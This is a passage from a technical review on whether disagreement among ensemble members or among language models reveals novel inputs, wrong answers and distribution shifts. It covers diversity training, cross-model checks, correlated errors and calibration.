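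A better score might fix some of this, but it could only use the information that the network retains. To estimate how much the network retains, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from novel ones, using the features that each network computes just before its final layer. The classifier learned from labelled examples of both kinds, which no real detector would have, and it still could not separate them cleanly. Even with the largest network they tried, which had learned from internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on photographs of new classes. Li and colleagues treat this as error that no method based on those features can remove. That may be slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

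A smaller experiment illustrates the cause. A network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks received pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. A detector that measured the distance from familiar features scored an AUROC of 0.54. Another network might have learned features that separate dogs from cats, but the same training would do little to make five networks learn them.

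### Training the members to differ

If ordinary training leaves the members too alike, one could reward them for being different. Agree to Disagree, also known as D-BAT, does this with two sets of data. On the labelled set, every member learns the correct labels as usual. On a separate set of unlabelled inputs from another distribution, each pair of members pays a penalty for agreeing. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, give the penalty as

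−ln [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two members give to the first member's preferred label. The expression in brackets is the chance that exactly one of them would choose that label if both answered at random according to their probabilities. If both give it 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

In the coloured-shapes example, suppose all the members rely on colour. If the unlabelled set contains blue triangles, the members would all agree on them and be penalised. A member could avoid the penalty by learning shape instead, which fits the labelled data just as well.

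DivDis uses the same two sets of data but trains members to be independent rather than to disagree. It minimises the mutual information between two members' labels over a batch of unlabelled inputs, so that knowing one member's label for an input doesn't help predict the other's. (The mutual information used as a disagreement score is different, because it compares the members' predictions on a single input.) Another term keeps the overall proportions of each member's labels close to an expected mix, since a member could otherwise minimise the mutual information by giving every input the same label. Two independent members with three equally common labels would still agree a third of the time, whereas D-BAT trains its members to disagree on every unlabelled input.

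Both methods need suitable unlabelled inputs. If the unlabelled set contains many familiar images, the penalty pushes the members to disagree on images much like the ones they are being trained to label correctly. Rubinstein and colleagues note that earlier tests used small, artificial problems in which familiar and unfamiliar data were easy to separate.

They had little success with either D-BAT or DivDis in their own tests on ImageNet. They took a large pretrained network, froze all but its last two layers, and trained five versions of those layers. The unlabelled data came from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. On mildly distorted photographs, D-BAT and DivDis both produced an average of 1.04 distinct labels per image, out of a possible five. An ordinary ensemble with the same frozen layers produced 1.09. The shared layers probably limited how much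 the members could disagree, so fully separate networks might disagree more.

Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a version that needs no unlabelled data. It applies the D-BAT penalty to the training images themselves and gives the most weight to those that the ensemble currently gets wrong. The members became far more varied. In the ensemble that best detected distorted photographs, the five members gave five different labels to almost every image, including familiar ones, so the number of different labels could not separate distorted images from familiar ones. A finer score did separate them. It takes the highest probability that any member gives to each class and adds these up. It averaged 3.98 on familiar photographs, 4.16 on mildly distorted ones and 4.46 on strongly distorted ones.

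A different ensemble was best at detecting new classes. Its members gave an average of 1.36 distinct labels per familiar image and 4.68 per image from iNaturalist, as one would want. But Rubinstein and colleagues picked each ensemble by its detection performance on the novel test sets, so a user who doesn't know whether to expect distortion or new classes could not make the same choice. They report that their score beat many other detectors, but some of that advantage may depend on this selection.

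### Learning from a mixed batch

In practice, unlabelled data often arrive as a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, describe a hospital that collects a week of X-rays, a few of which may show a new disease. Their method starts from a classifier that already works well and proceeds as follows:

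1. Make several copies of the classifier and assign each copy a different label, such as "healthy" or "pneumonia".
2. Give every X-ray in the unlabelled batch the copy's assigned label, even though it will often be wrong.
3. Train each copy further on the original labelled data together with the relabelled batch.
4. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of familiar images is at its highest.

The last step limits the disagreement to novel inputs. A familiar X-ray with the wrong label contradicts similar X-rays in the labelled data, and networks usually take longer to learn such labels. Novel X-rays have no correctly labelled counterparts, so each copy quickly learns to give them the label it was assigned. If training stops in time, the copies disagree only on novel X-rays, but if it continues for too long, they disagree on familiar ones too. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping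 time exists for a two-layer network when the data form well-separated clusters of similar size.

They tested the method mainly by splitting the classes of standard image collections in half. Half the classes were familiar, and the unlabelled batch contained equal numbers of familiar and novel images. The detection score was the average distance between the members' predicted probabilities. For comparison, they also trained a simple classifier to tell the training data from the batch. The AUROCs were:

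| Familiar and novel classes | Ordinary ensemble | Training data or batch? | Regularised disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes and the other five | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and the other 50 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

For CIFAR-10, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as novel at 95% recall fell from 61% to 43%, and this gain comes from disagreement itself. On easier tasks, where the novel images came from a different collection, the AUROC was 0.99 or higher. Țifrea and colleagues also report that the method still works when the batch contains far fewer novel images than familiar ones.

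### Novelty of another kind

The test images in these experiments were new, but they came from the same novel classes as the unlabelled batch. The hospital's copies learn to disagree about the disease in that week's X-rays. Their training does not specifically make them disagree about another disease that appears a month later, unless it looks similar. D-BAT and DivDis share this weakness, because they too create disagreement only on the inputs they receive.

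Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how far such training carries over, although they used single classifiers. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "unseen" class. It then correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

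They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of novel images. It improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. However, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on images that belonged to familiar classes but looked different, presumably because the training had lowered the network's confidence on unusual images in general.

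The features that help also vary with the type of novelty. Li and colleagues selected the features of one network that best separated ImageNet from a set of new classes. Detection of those classes improved, but detection of textures and iNaturalist images got worse.

Țifrea and colleagues avoid part of the problem by repeating the procedure every week. If the new disease is in the latest batch, the copies can learn to disagree about it. However, the detector needs retraining each time, and it can adapt to a new kind of case only after some have arrived.

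Other methods try to make the members differ without using examples of novel inputs. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, trained members to use different parts of the same image. They computed a map for each member of the regions that most influenced its answer, and penalized similarity between the maps. On ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting images very unlike the training data rose from 0.827 for an ordinary ensemble to 0.860, but for images of similar classes it rose only from 0.750 to 0.753.

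These gains did not come with more varied answers. One measure Dereka and colleagues used is the number of images that two members get wrong in different ways, divided by the number they get wrong in the same way. On ImageNet, this ratio was 0.09 both for an ordinary ensemble and for the one they trained to use different regions. A rival method that directly encourages varied outputs raised the ratio to 2.43 and its members' average error from 25% to 35%, yet it detected novel images about as well as the ordinary ensemble. These results suggest that making members' answers more varied is not enough to improve an ensemble's detection of novelty. They don't show how well a disagreement score would have done, because Dereka and colleagues detected novelty from the members' averaged outputs.

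### Disagreement about what happens next

A classifier's answers can rarely be checked while it is in use. Predictions of the next moment of a process can be checked almost at once, which makes prediction error a stronger competitor to disagreement as a sign of novel inputs. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight novelty detectors on a simulated lunar lander whose controller had learned by reinforcement learning. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered physics. Each fault began partway through the flight.

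One detector was an ensemble whose members each predicted the lander's next state from its current state and the controller's action. It used the variance of their predictions as its warning score. Its mean AUROC was 0.72, fourth of the eight detectors, and it was not the best for any fault. The best detector on average, at 0.87, also used an ensemble to predict the next state, but its score was the distance between the actual next state and the ensemble's closest prediction.

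Checking predictions against the outcome can reveal a change that disagreement misses. Suppose a fault makes each of the lander's engines push twice as hard. At first, the lander's state and the action may both be familiar, so the members agree on what will happen next, and they are all wrong. The prediction error can rise immediately. Because the fault changes the relation between inputs and outcomes but not the inputs themselves, disagreement would rise only if the fault later carried the lander into unfamiliar states.

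With thresholds that caught 95% of the faulty steps, disagreement wrongly flagged an average of 64% of normal steps, compared with 38% for the detector based on prediction error. Disagreement raised the alarm sooner, after an average of 132 steps instead of 272. But Mittag and colleagues had given the prediction-error detector a very cautious alarm threshold, so the delays are weak evidence of which signal is faster. They present the experiment as a demonstration of their benchmark, and a single simulated task can't establish a general ranking.

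Mittag and colleagues' control for time matters for anyone who monitors disagreement during a long task. On flights with no fault, the disagreement score tended to be higher later in the flight, and it separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of between 0.64 and 0.68. They therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight. Comparing late steps with early ones would have made disagreement seem to detect faults even in flights that had none.

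## Does disagreement between language models reveal unfamiliar questions or wrong answers?

Most studies of disagreement between language models test whether it marks wrong answers, not whether it marks novel questions. An image classifier has a known list of classes, but few people outside a large language model's developer know what it was trained on, so it is hard to write a question that is certainly novel to it. The few direct tests of novelty give mixed results, but the evidence on wrong answers is better. Comparing models catches some errors that a single model repeats every time, but it misses the many errors that models share.

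### Tests on novel inputs

Some of the earliest evidence comes from translation. *Wat zei je?* (2020) sampled several translations of each sentence from a system trained to translate German, and measured how much the wording varied. The samples were consistent for one familiar German sentence and differed subtly for some that the system was less certain about. When the input wasn't German, the samples were "wildly inconsistent".

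An unfamiliar language can also reduce disagreement. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, tested ensembles of translation and speech-recognition models. The translation models sometimes copied text in an unfamiliar language straight into their output. Ensemble members agree when they all copy the same sentence, so the copying made even the disagreement measures unreliable.

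*Quantifying Uncertainty in Foundation Models via Ensembles*, a 2022 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested ensembles on artificial strings, arithmetic problems and general questions that were increasingly far from the training data. Disagreement gave better estimates of uncertainty than the probability a single model assigned to its output. That probability is a fairly weak baseline, since some of the scores that beat disagreement with image classifiers were better than it.

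The easiest way to find questions that are novel to a chatbot is to ask about events after its training cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that the average squared error of GPT-5.1's forecasts jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. Human forecasters found questions from before and after the cutoffs about equally hard. A question about November 2024 is novel to GPT-5.1 but familiar to DeepSeek-V3.2, so comparing their answers might expose the gap in GPT-5.1's knowledge. Two models with the same cutoff would share the gap.

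*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) comes closest to directly testing disagreement at the cutoff. Seven models converted transcripts of financial calls from 2024 into numerical measures, and two of the models had cutoffs within that year. DeepSeek's disagreement with the consensus rose from 0.457 before its cutoff to 0.485 after it, while Qwen's was almost unchanged, at 0.849 before and 0.851 after. Even DeepSeek's small rise may have nothing to do with the cutoff, because the later calls could have been harder for every model to interpret. On the other hand, the models were given the whole transcript, so a later date may not have made the task much less familiar.

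Facts that have changed since the cutoff are a harder case. A model may, for example, name a company's former chief executive every time it is asked. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeated outdated answers across independent samples, so measures based on consistency rated those answers as reliable. But classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, with labelled examples of changed facts, recognised such facts with a mean AUROC of 0.81, or 0.89 with a more careful procedure. The models evidently held information about the change that their answers didn't show.

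Refusals also make disagreement harder to interpret. On questions about events after the cutoff, *LLMLagBench* (2025) found refusal rates from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5-Flash. A model that refuses every time has a sample disagreement of 0, even though its refusals are a strong sign that the question is novel. If another model guesses, cross-model disagreement will be high, but it may reflect only how the two developers trained their models to handle uncertainty.

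Novel questions need not produce wrong answers either. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 73% of claims from before its cutoff and 80% of later ones, so a perfect novelty detector would have flagged the claims that GPT-4o judged more accurately. On forecasting questions, however, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when models stated more than 90% confidence about events after their cutoffs, they were wrong 27% of the time. That study measured stated confidence, not disagreement, so it does not show whether comparing the models would have exposed those errors.

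### Semantic entropy and repeated errors

Semantic entropy is the best-known score based on repeated answers. The user samples several answers to the same question, and a separate language model groups those that mean the same thing. The score is the entropy of the distribution of answers over these groups.

Suppose ten answers to "When did the US enter the Second World War?" are all worded differently, but six mean 1942 and four mean 1941. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.97 bits, which reflects only the disagreement about the year.

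If all ten sampled answers mean 1942 and that year is wrong, semantic entropy is 0 despite the error. Such errors are common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports on 265,000 samples, 50 for each case, from competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On GPQA Diamond, 77% of entries showed high consistency, and the consistent answer was wrong in 48% of those. Drawing more samples from the same model wouldn't help with these questions, because the samples already agree.

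### Checking one model against another

When a model repeats the same wrong answer, a second model may give a different one. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included question answering, translation, summarisation and arithmetic. Among the 5% of answers on which a model's own samples varied least, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher when the answer was wrong. The difference shrank as the model's own samples became more varied.

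Their recommended score adds sample disagreement to the cross-model term, and the sum equals 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers.

To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues used ten samples for each score. Sample disagreement used ten from one model, and the combined score used two from each of the five models. The combined score had a higher average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

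The cross-model term was less useful by itself. When Hamidieh and colleagues let the system decline its most doubtful answers, sample disagreement gave a lower overall error rate than the cross-model term on seven of the ten tasks. Summarisation was one of the term's weakest cases, since two good summaries can have little in common. The term works best when correct answers resemble each other and wrong ones vary. It is reasonable to expect this of answers about the date of a battle, but not of advice on how to word a difficult letter.

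Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper check. The second model doesn't write an answer. It reads the first model's answer, and the score measures how improbable the second model finds each token:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the second model gives to token t after the question and the earlier tokens. In their illustration, Llama-3-8B answers that the US entered the war in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 0.02, the perplexity would be 50. An answer with probability 0.8 would score 1.25. A companion score, cross-model entropy, measures how spread out the second model's predictions are at each position, whichever token the first model actually wrote.

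Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), trivia with and without a supporting passage (TriviaQA), and school arithmetic (GSM8K). The table gives mean AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, for pairs in which the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the first:

| Score | Extra work | MMLU | Trivia with passage | Trivia without passage | GSM8K |
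|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | second model reads the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | second model reads the answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Whether the two answers differ | second model writes its own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The simplest comparison, whether the two answers differ, has the best result in three of the four columns. But the 0.90 on arithmetic is probably due largely to the second model's accuracy. If the second model were always right, every disagreement would be an error by the first, and the AUROC would be 1. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the arithmetic problems, while one of the models it checked solved 24%. This comparison requires Qwen to answer each problem itself, so its answers could be used instead of the weaker model's.

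On MMLU, cross-model perplexity worked about as well when the two models had similar accuracy as when they were far apart, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain why it works. For example, OLMo-7B answered 56% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 72%, yet Qwen's perplexity detected OLMo's errors with an AUROC of 0.90. The entropy of OLMo's own predictions scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Training on different data seems to have led the two models to make different confident errors.

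In another case the method was worse than guessing. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had accuracies within one percentage point of each other on trivia, and Qwen's perplexity detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the entropy of Mistral's own predictions. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, so these results don't show whether a weaker model can usefully check a stronger one.

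### The arithmetic of shared errors

How much a second model can catch depends on how often the two models are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work this out for models that accept or reject claims. Let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts a false claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. Their error rates are p₁ and p₂. False agreement is the chance that both E₁ and E₂ are 1, which is the average of their product. By the definition of covariance,

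FA = p₁p₂ + Cov(E₁, E₂).

The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)). Covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, so

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement can't exceed the smaller error rate, because the more accurate model can't share more errors than it makes. It also can't fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, which matters only when the error rates add up to more than 100%.

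Now take error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors give a false agreement of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.218, so each 0.1 of correlation adds about 0.65 percentage points, up to the limit of 5% at a correlation of 0.69. The same algebra applies to any set of yes-or-no questions. For 1,000 of them:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Share of the better model's errors exposed |
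|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 140 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 101 | 2.7% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the less accurate model makes every error the better one makes, plus 50 of its own. Every disagreement is then a mistake by the less accurate model, so it is useless as a check on the better one. Each model's error rate is the same across the rows, so a user can't tell from accuracy figures alone which row applies.

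When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. The chance that they agree on a wrong answer is the chance that both are wrong multiplied by the chance that their answers match when both are wrong.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models' wrong answers match on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even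 after Kim and colleagues allowed for developer and other shared characteristics, so more accurate models may not be better at revealing one another's errors.

Random choice underestimates how often unrelated models would pick the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two models with nothing else in common will match 54% of the time when both are wrong. Some of the agreement Kim and colleagues measured therefore comes from the questions. This matters for explaining the errors, but a user who relies on agreement receives the same wrong answer from both models either way.

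Larger groups have the same problem. If every pair of n judges has an error correlation of ρ, the group gives about as much independent information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged 1,000 items, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

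Repeated samples from one model can add even less information. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities and collected 2.5 million answers. Most of a model's error on a question was the same in every sample (correlation 0.91), so averaging thirty samples was equivalent to averaging only 1.1 independent ones and cut the typical error by a median of 1.7%. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

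Averages over pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. For open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, estimates based on pairwise correlation understated the rate of such failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. When the same GPQA science questions were multiple-choice, the rate was close to zero, presumably because some model in a large group will guess correctly.

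### A test on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If this is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, questions that only one or two models missed will have raised it.) Manrique and colleagues conclude that the errors are mostly shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong option.

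A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. The vote was still more accurate than eleven of the models and about ten percentage points better than their average, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding from the best model's lead that voting doesn't help. Voting is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but it can't correct an error that most of the models make.

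They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions.

One of the hardest questions concerned a 2024 ruling of the Constitutional Court, which Manrique and colleagues think was too recent to be in the models' training data. Fourteen of the fifteen models got it wrong. If 87% of them chose the same wrong option, as was typical, then twelve models agreed on a wrong answer to a novel question. A lawyer who asked several of them would probably have seen no disagreement.

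### A lower bound from contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some false agreement without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about both separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever claim that is. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on false agreement.

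Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, and the bound shows that it is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both do, their verdicts look exactly like a correct agreement, and checking for contradictions cannot reveal the error.

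Gorbett and colleagues applied this bound to 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Before any correction, the bound recovered 71–98% of the false agreement between the models' answers. Much of this came from models that tended to answer "yes" to everything, and after correcting for that tendency, the bound recovered 30–78%. On three of the four datasets, 8–37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the bound could guarantee only that 2–11% was false.

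If a model never contradicts itself, the bound is zero, however many errors it shares with other models. The method also works only if the claims in each pair are real opposites. If a badly written pair contains two true claims, accepting both is correct, and the bound no longer holds.

### Can users choose models that fail differently?

A common precaution is to take the second model from another family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to classify claims and are trained on claims with known answers. With one kind of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family is a poor guide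 to choosing a pair.

The formula helps explain the small benefit. If two models are each wrong on 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 15% lowers false agreement to 6.8%. Replacing an accurate checker with a less accurate one from another family might therefore increase false agreement. The probes had lower false agreement than the models' written answers, about 9% instead of 13%, because they made fewer errors, although those errors were at least as correlated.

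Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide than family. They compared how 38 models responded to 100 open-ended prompts, using a file compressor. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of two responses and C(xy) is the compressed length of both joined together, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

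Two responses that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Responses that share more structure compress better together, so their distance is smaller. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance predictable from length and the mix of characters, leaving a measure of how differently the models arrange their text.

They tested whether this compression measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after controlling for the models' accuracy, the similarity of their responses in meaning, and how tempting each question's wrong answers were. More distant pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, with an average correlation of −0.22. The correlation weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 when they used better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after they controlled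 for the compression measure.

Groups of five models chosen for high diversity on this measure gave wrong majority answers to 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other equally accurate groups. Tieman and Markou suggest that this improvement is modest because current models are too alike for any selection method to help much.

Another option is to accept that models share errors and look for signs of them. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to find false claims among those that both probes had accepted, which disagreement would miss. On the datasets it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.82, and a version that used only one model's activations did just as well. Distribution shift weakened the detector. On unseen datasets the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, and it was below 0.5 in 67 of 428 tests with one kind of probe.

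### Why agreement is weaker evidence

When two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so we can detect an error without a label. If they disagree on 12% of such questions, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one model has an error rate of 6% or more. The disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong or whether the question was novel, ambiguous or merely difficult.

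Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that their answer is right. It makes the answer more likely to be right if the models are fairly accurate and their errors don't overlap too much, but the answers alone can't establish either condition. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, the only upper limit on the rate of false agreement is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. In their tests, this limit was typically 71–94% for the models' answers, while the actual rate of false agreement was 2–33%.

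Two models can agree more often while also sharing more errors. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, raising the correlation between the models' errors from 0 to 0.69 cuts disagreements from 140 to 50 per 1,000 questions but raises shared errors from 5 to 50. Someone who watched only the disagreement rate would think the models had become more reliable, even though their error rates had not changed.

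Letting models discuss their answers can also make them agree more without making them more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič had groups of copies of the same model read each other's estimates and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of estimates within a group fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared barely changed.

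## Can disagreement over many inputs show that a shift is harming a model?

The average disagreement over a batch of inputs is often close to a model's error rate, even though disagreement is an unreliable guide to any single input. This holds under many distribution shifts but fails under others, and telling which usually requires labels. Some newer tests train a second model to disagree with the first wherever the familiar data allow it. These tests can detect some harmful shifts from as few as ten unlabelled inputs.

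### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs can disagree on as few as 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, or as many as 20%, if they are never wrong on the same one. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks trained on separate data tend to fall in the middle of this range, so their disagreement rate roughly equals their error rate. Jiang and colleagues found nearly the same for networks that share their training data and differ only in random factors such as their starting weights. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, networks with different starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. The disagreement rate also tracked the small changes in error from altering a network's width, depth or batch size.

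With two classes, the pattern amounts to a claim about shared errors. The classifiers disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong, so

disagreement rate = p₁ + p₂ − 2FA,

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and FA is the rate of false agreement. If both error rates are 10%, the disagreement rate is 10% only when FA is 5%, which means that the classifiers make half their mistakes together. By the formula for shared errors, that requires a correlation of 0.44. If a shift makes them share more mistakes than that, disagreement will understate the error rate.

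Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. They consider an ensemble of every network that a training procedure could produce, in which the probability of a class is the share of networks that choose it. If the ensemble is calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the photographs that 80% of the networks classify as cats are cats. They prove that calibration makes the expected disagreement rate of two random networks equal the expected error rate of one.

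The proof for two classes starts with all the inputs for which a share q of the networks choose class 1. Two random networks disagree on each of these inputs with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of these inputs belong to class 1, and a random network gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q belong to class 2, and a random network gets each of those wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). The disagreement and error rates are equal for every value of q, so they are equal over the whole batch.

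For example, suppose 80% of networks choose "cat" for each of 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. Disagreement depends only on the networks' answers, but the error rate depends on what the photographs show:

| Cats among the 1,000 photographs | Error rate of a random network | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (calibrated) | 32% | 32% |
| 600 | 44% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 32% |

Even in the calibrated case, the error rate and the disagreement rate differ on each photograph. A randomly chosen network is wrong about a cat 20% of the time and about a dog 80% of the time, while the disagreement rate is 32% for both. The differences cancel only when averaged over the batch, which helps explain why disagreement can estimate an error rate well without showing which answers are wrong.

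### Calibration is hard to check

The theorem applies to shifted data as long as the ensemble is calibrated on those data. Jiang and colleagues tested this with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in most cases. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

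Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. People who use disagreement because they lack labels must first know that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking this takes labels. They could use those labels to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted this and added the caveat to the final version of their paper.

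Kirsch and Gal also show that calibration is least reliable when users need it most. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, then tested them on more CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. On both test sets, three measures of calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, the shifted set.

However, the error rate still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, and the gap between them levelled off. Kirsch and Gal acknowledge that calibration doesn't explain this. Their objection therefore weakens the theorem as a reason to trust disagreement under shift, but it doesn't refute the observed relationship. They also point out that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's probabilities predict. In the example, an ensemble that gives "cat" a probability of 80% predicts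 a 32% error rate for networks drawn from it at random. A user who estimates the error rate from disagreement is therefore relying on the ensemble's confidence, even if they never look at a confidence score.

### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Another approach relies on a pattern across many models instead of assuming calibration. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, for many shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly. When models are plotted with familiar accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, the points fall close to a straight line, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. The line fits best after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts each accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

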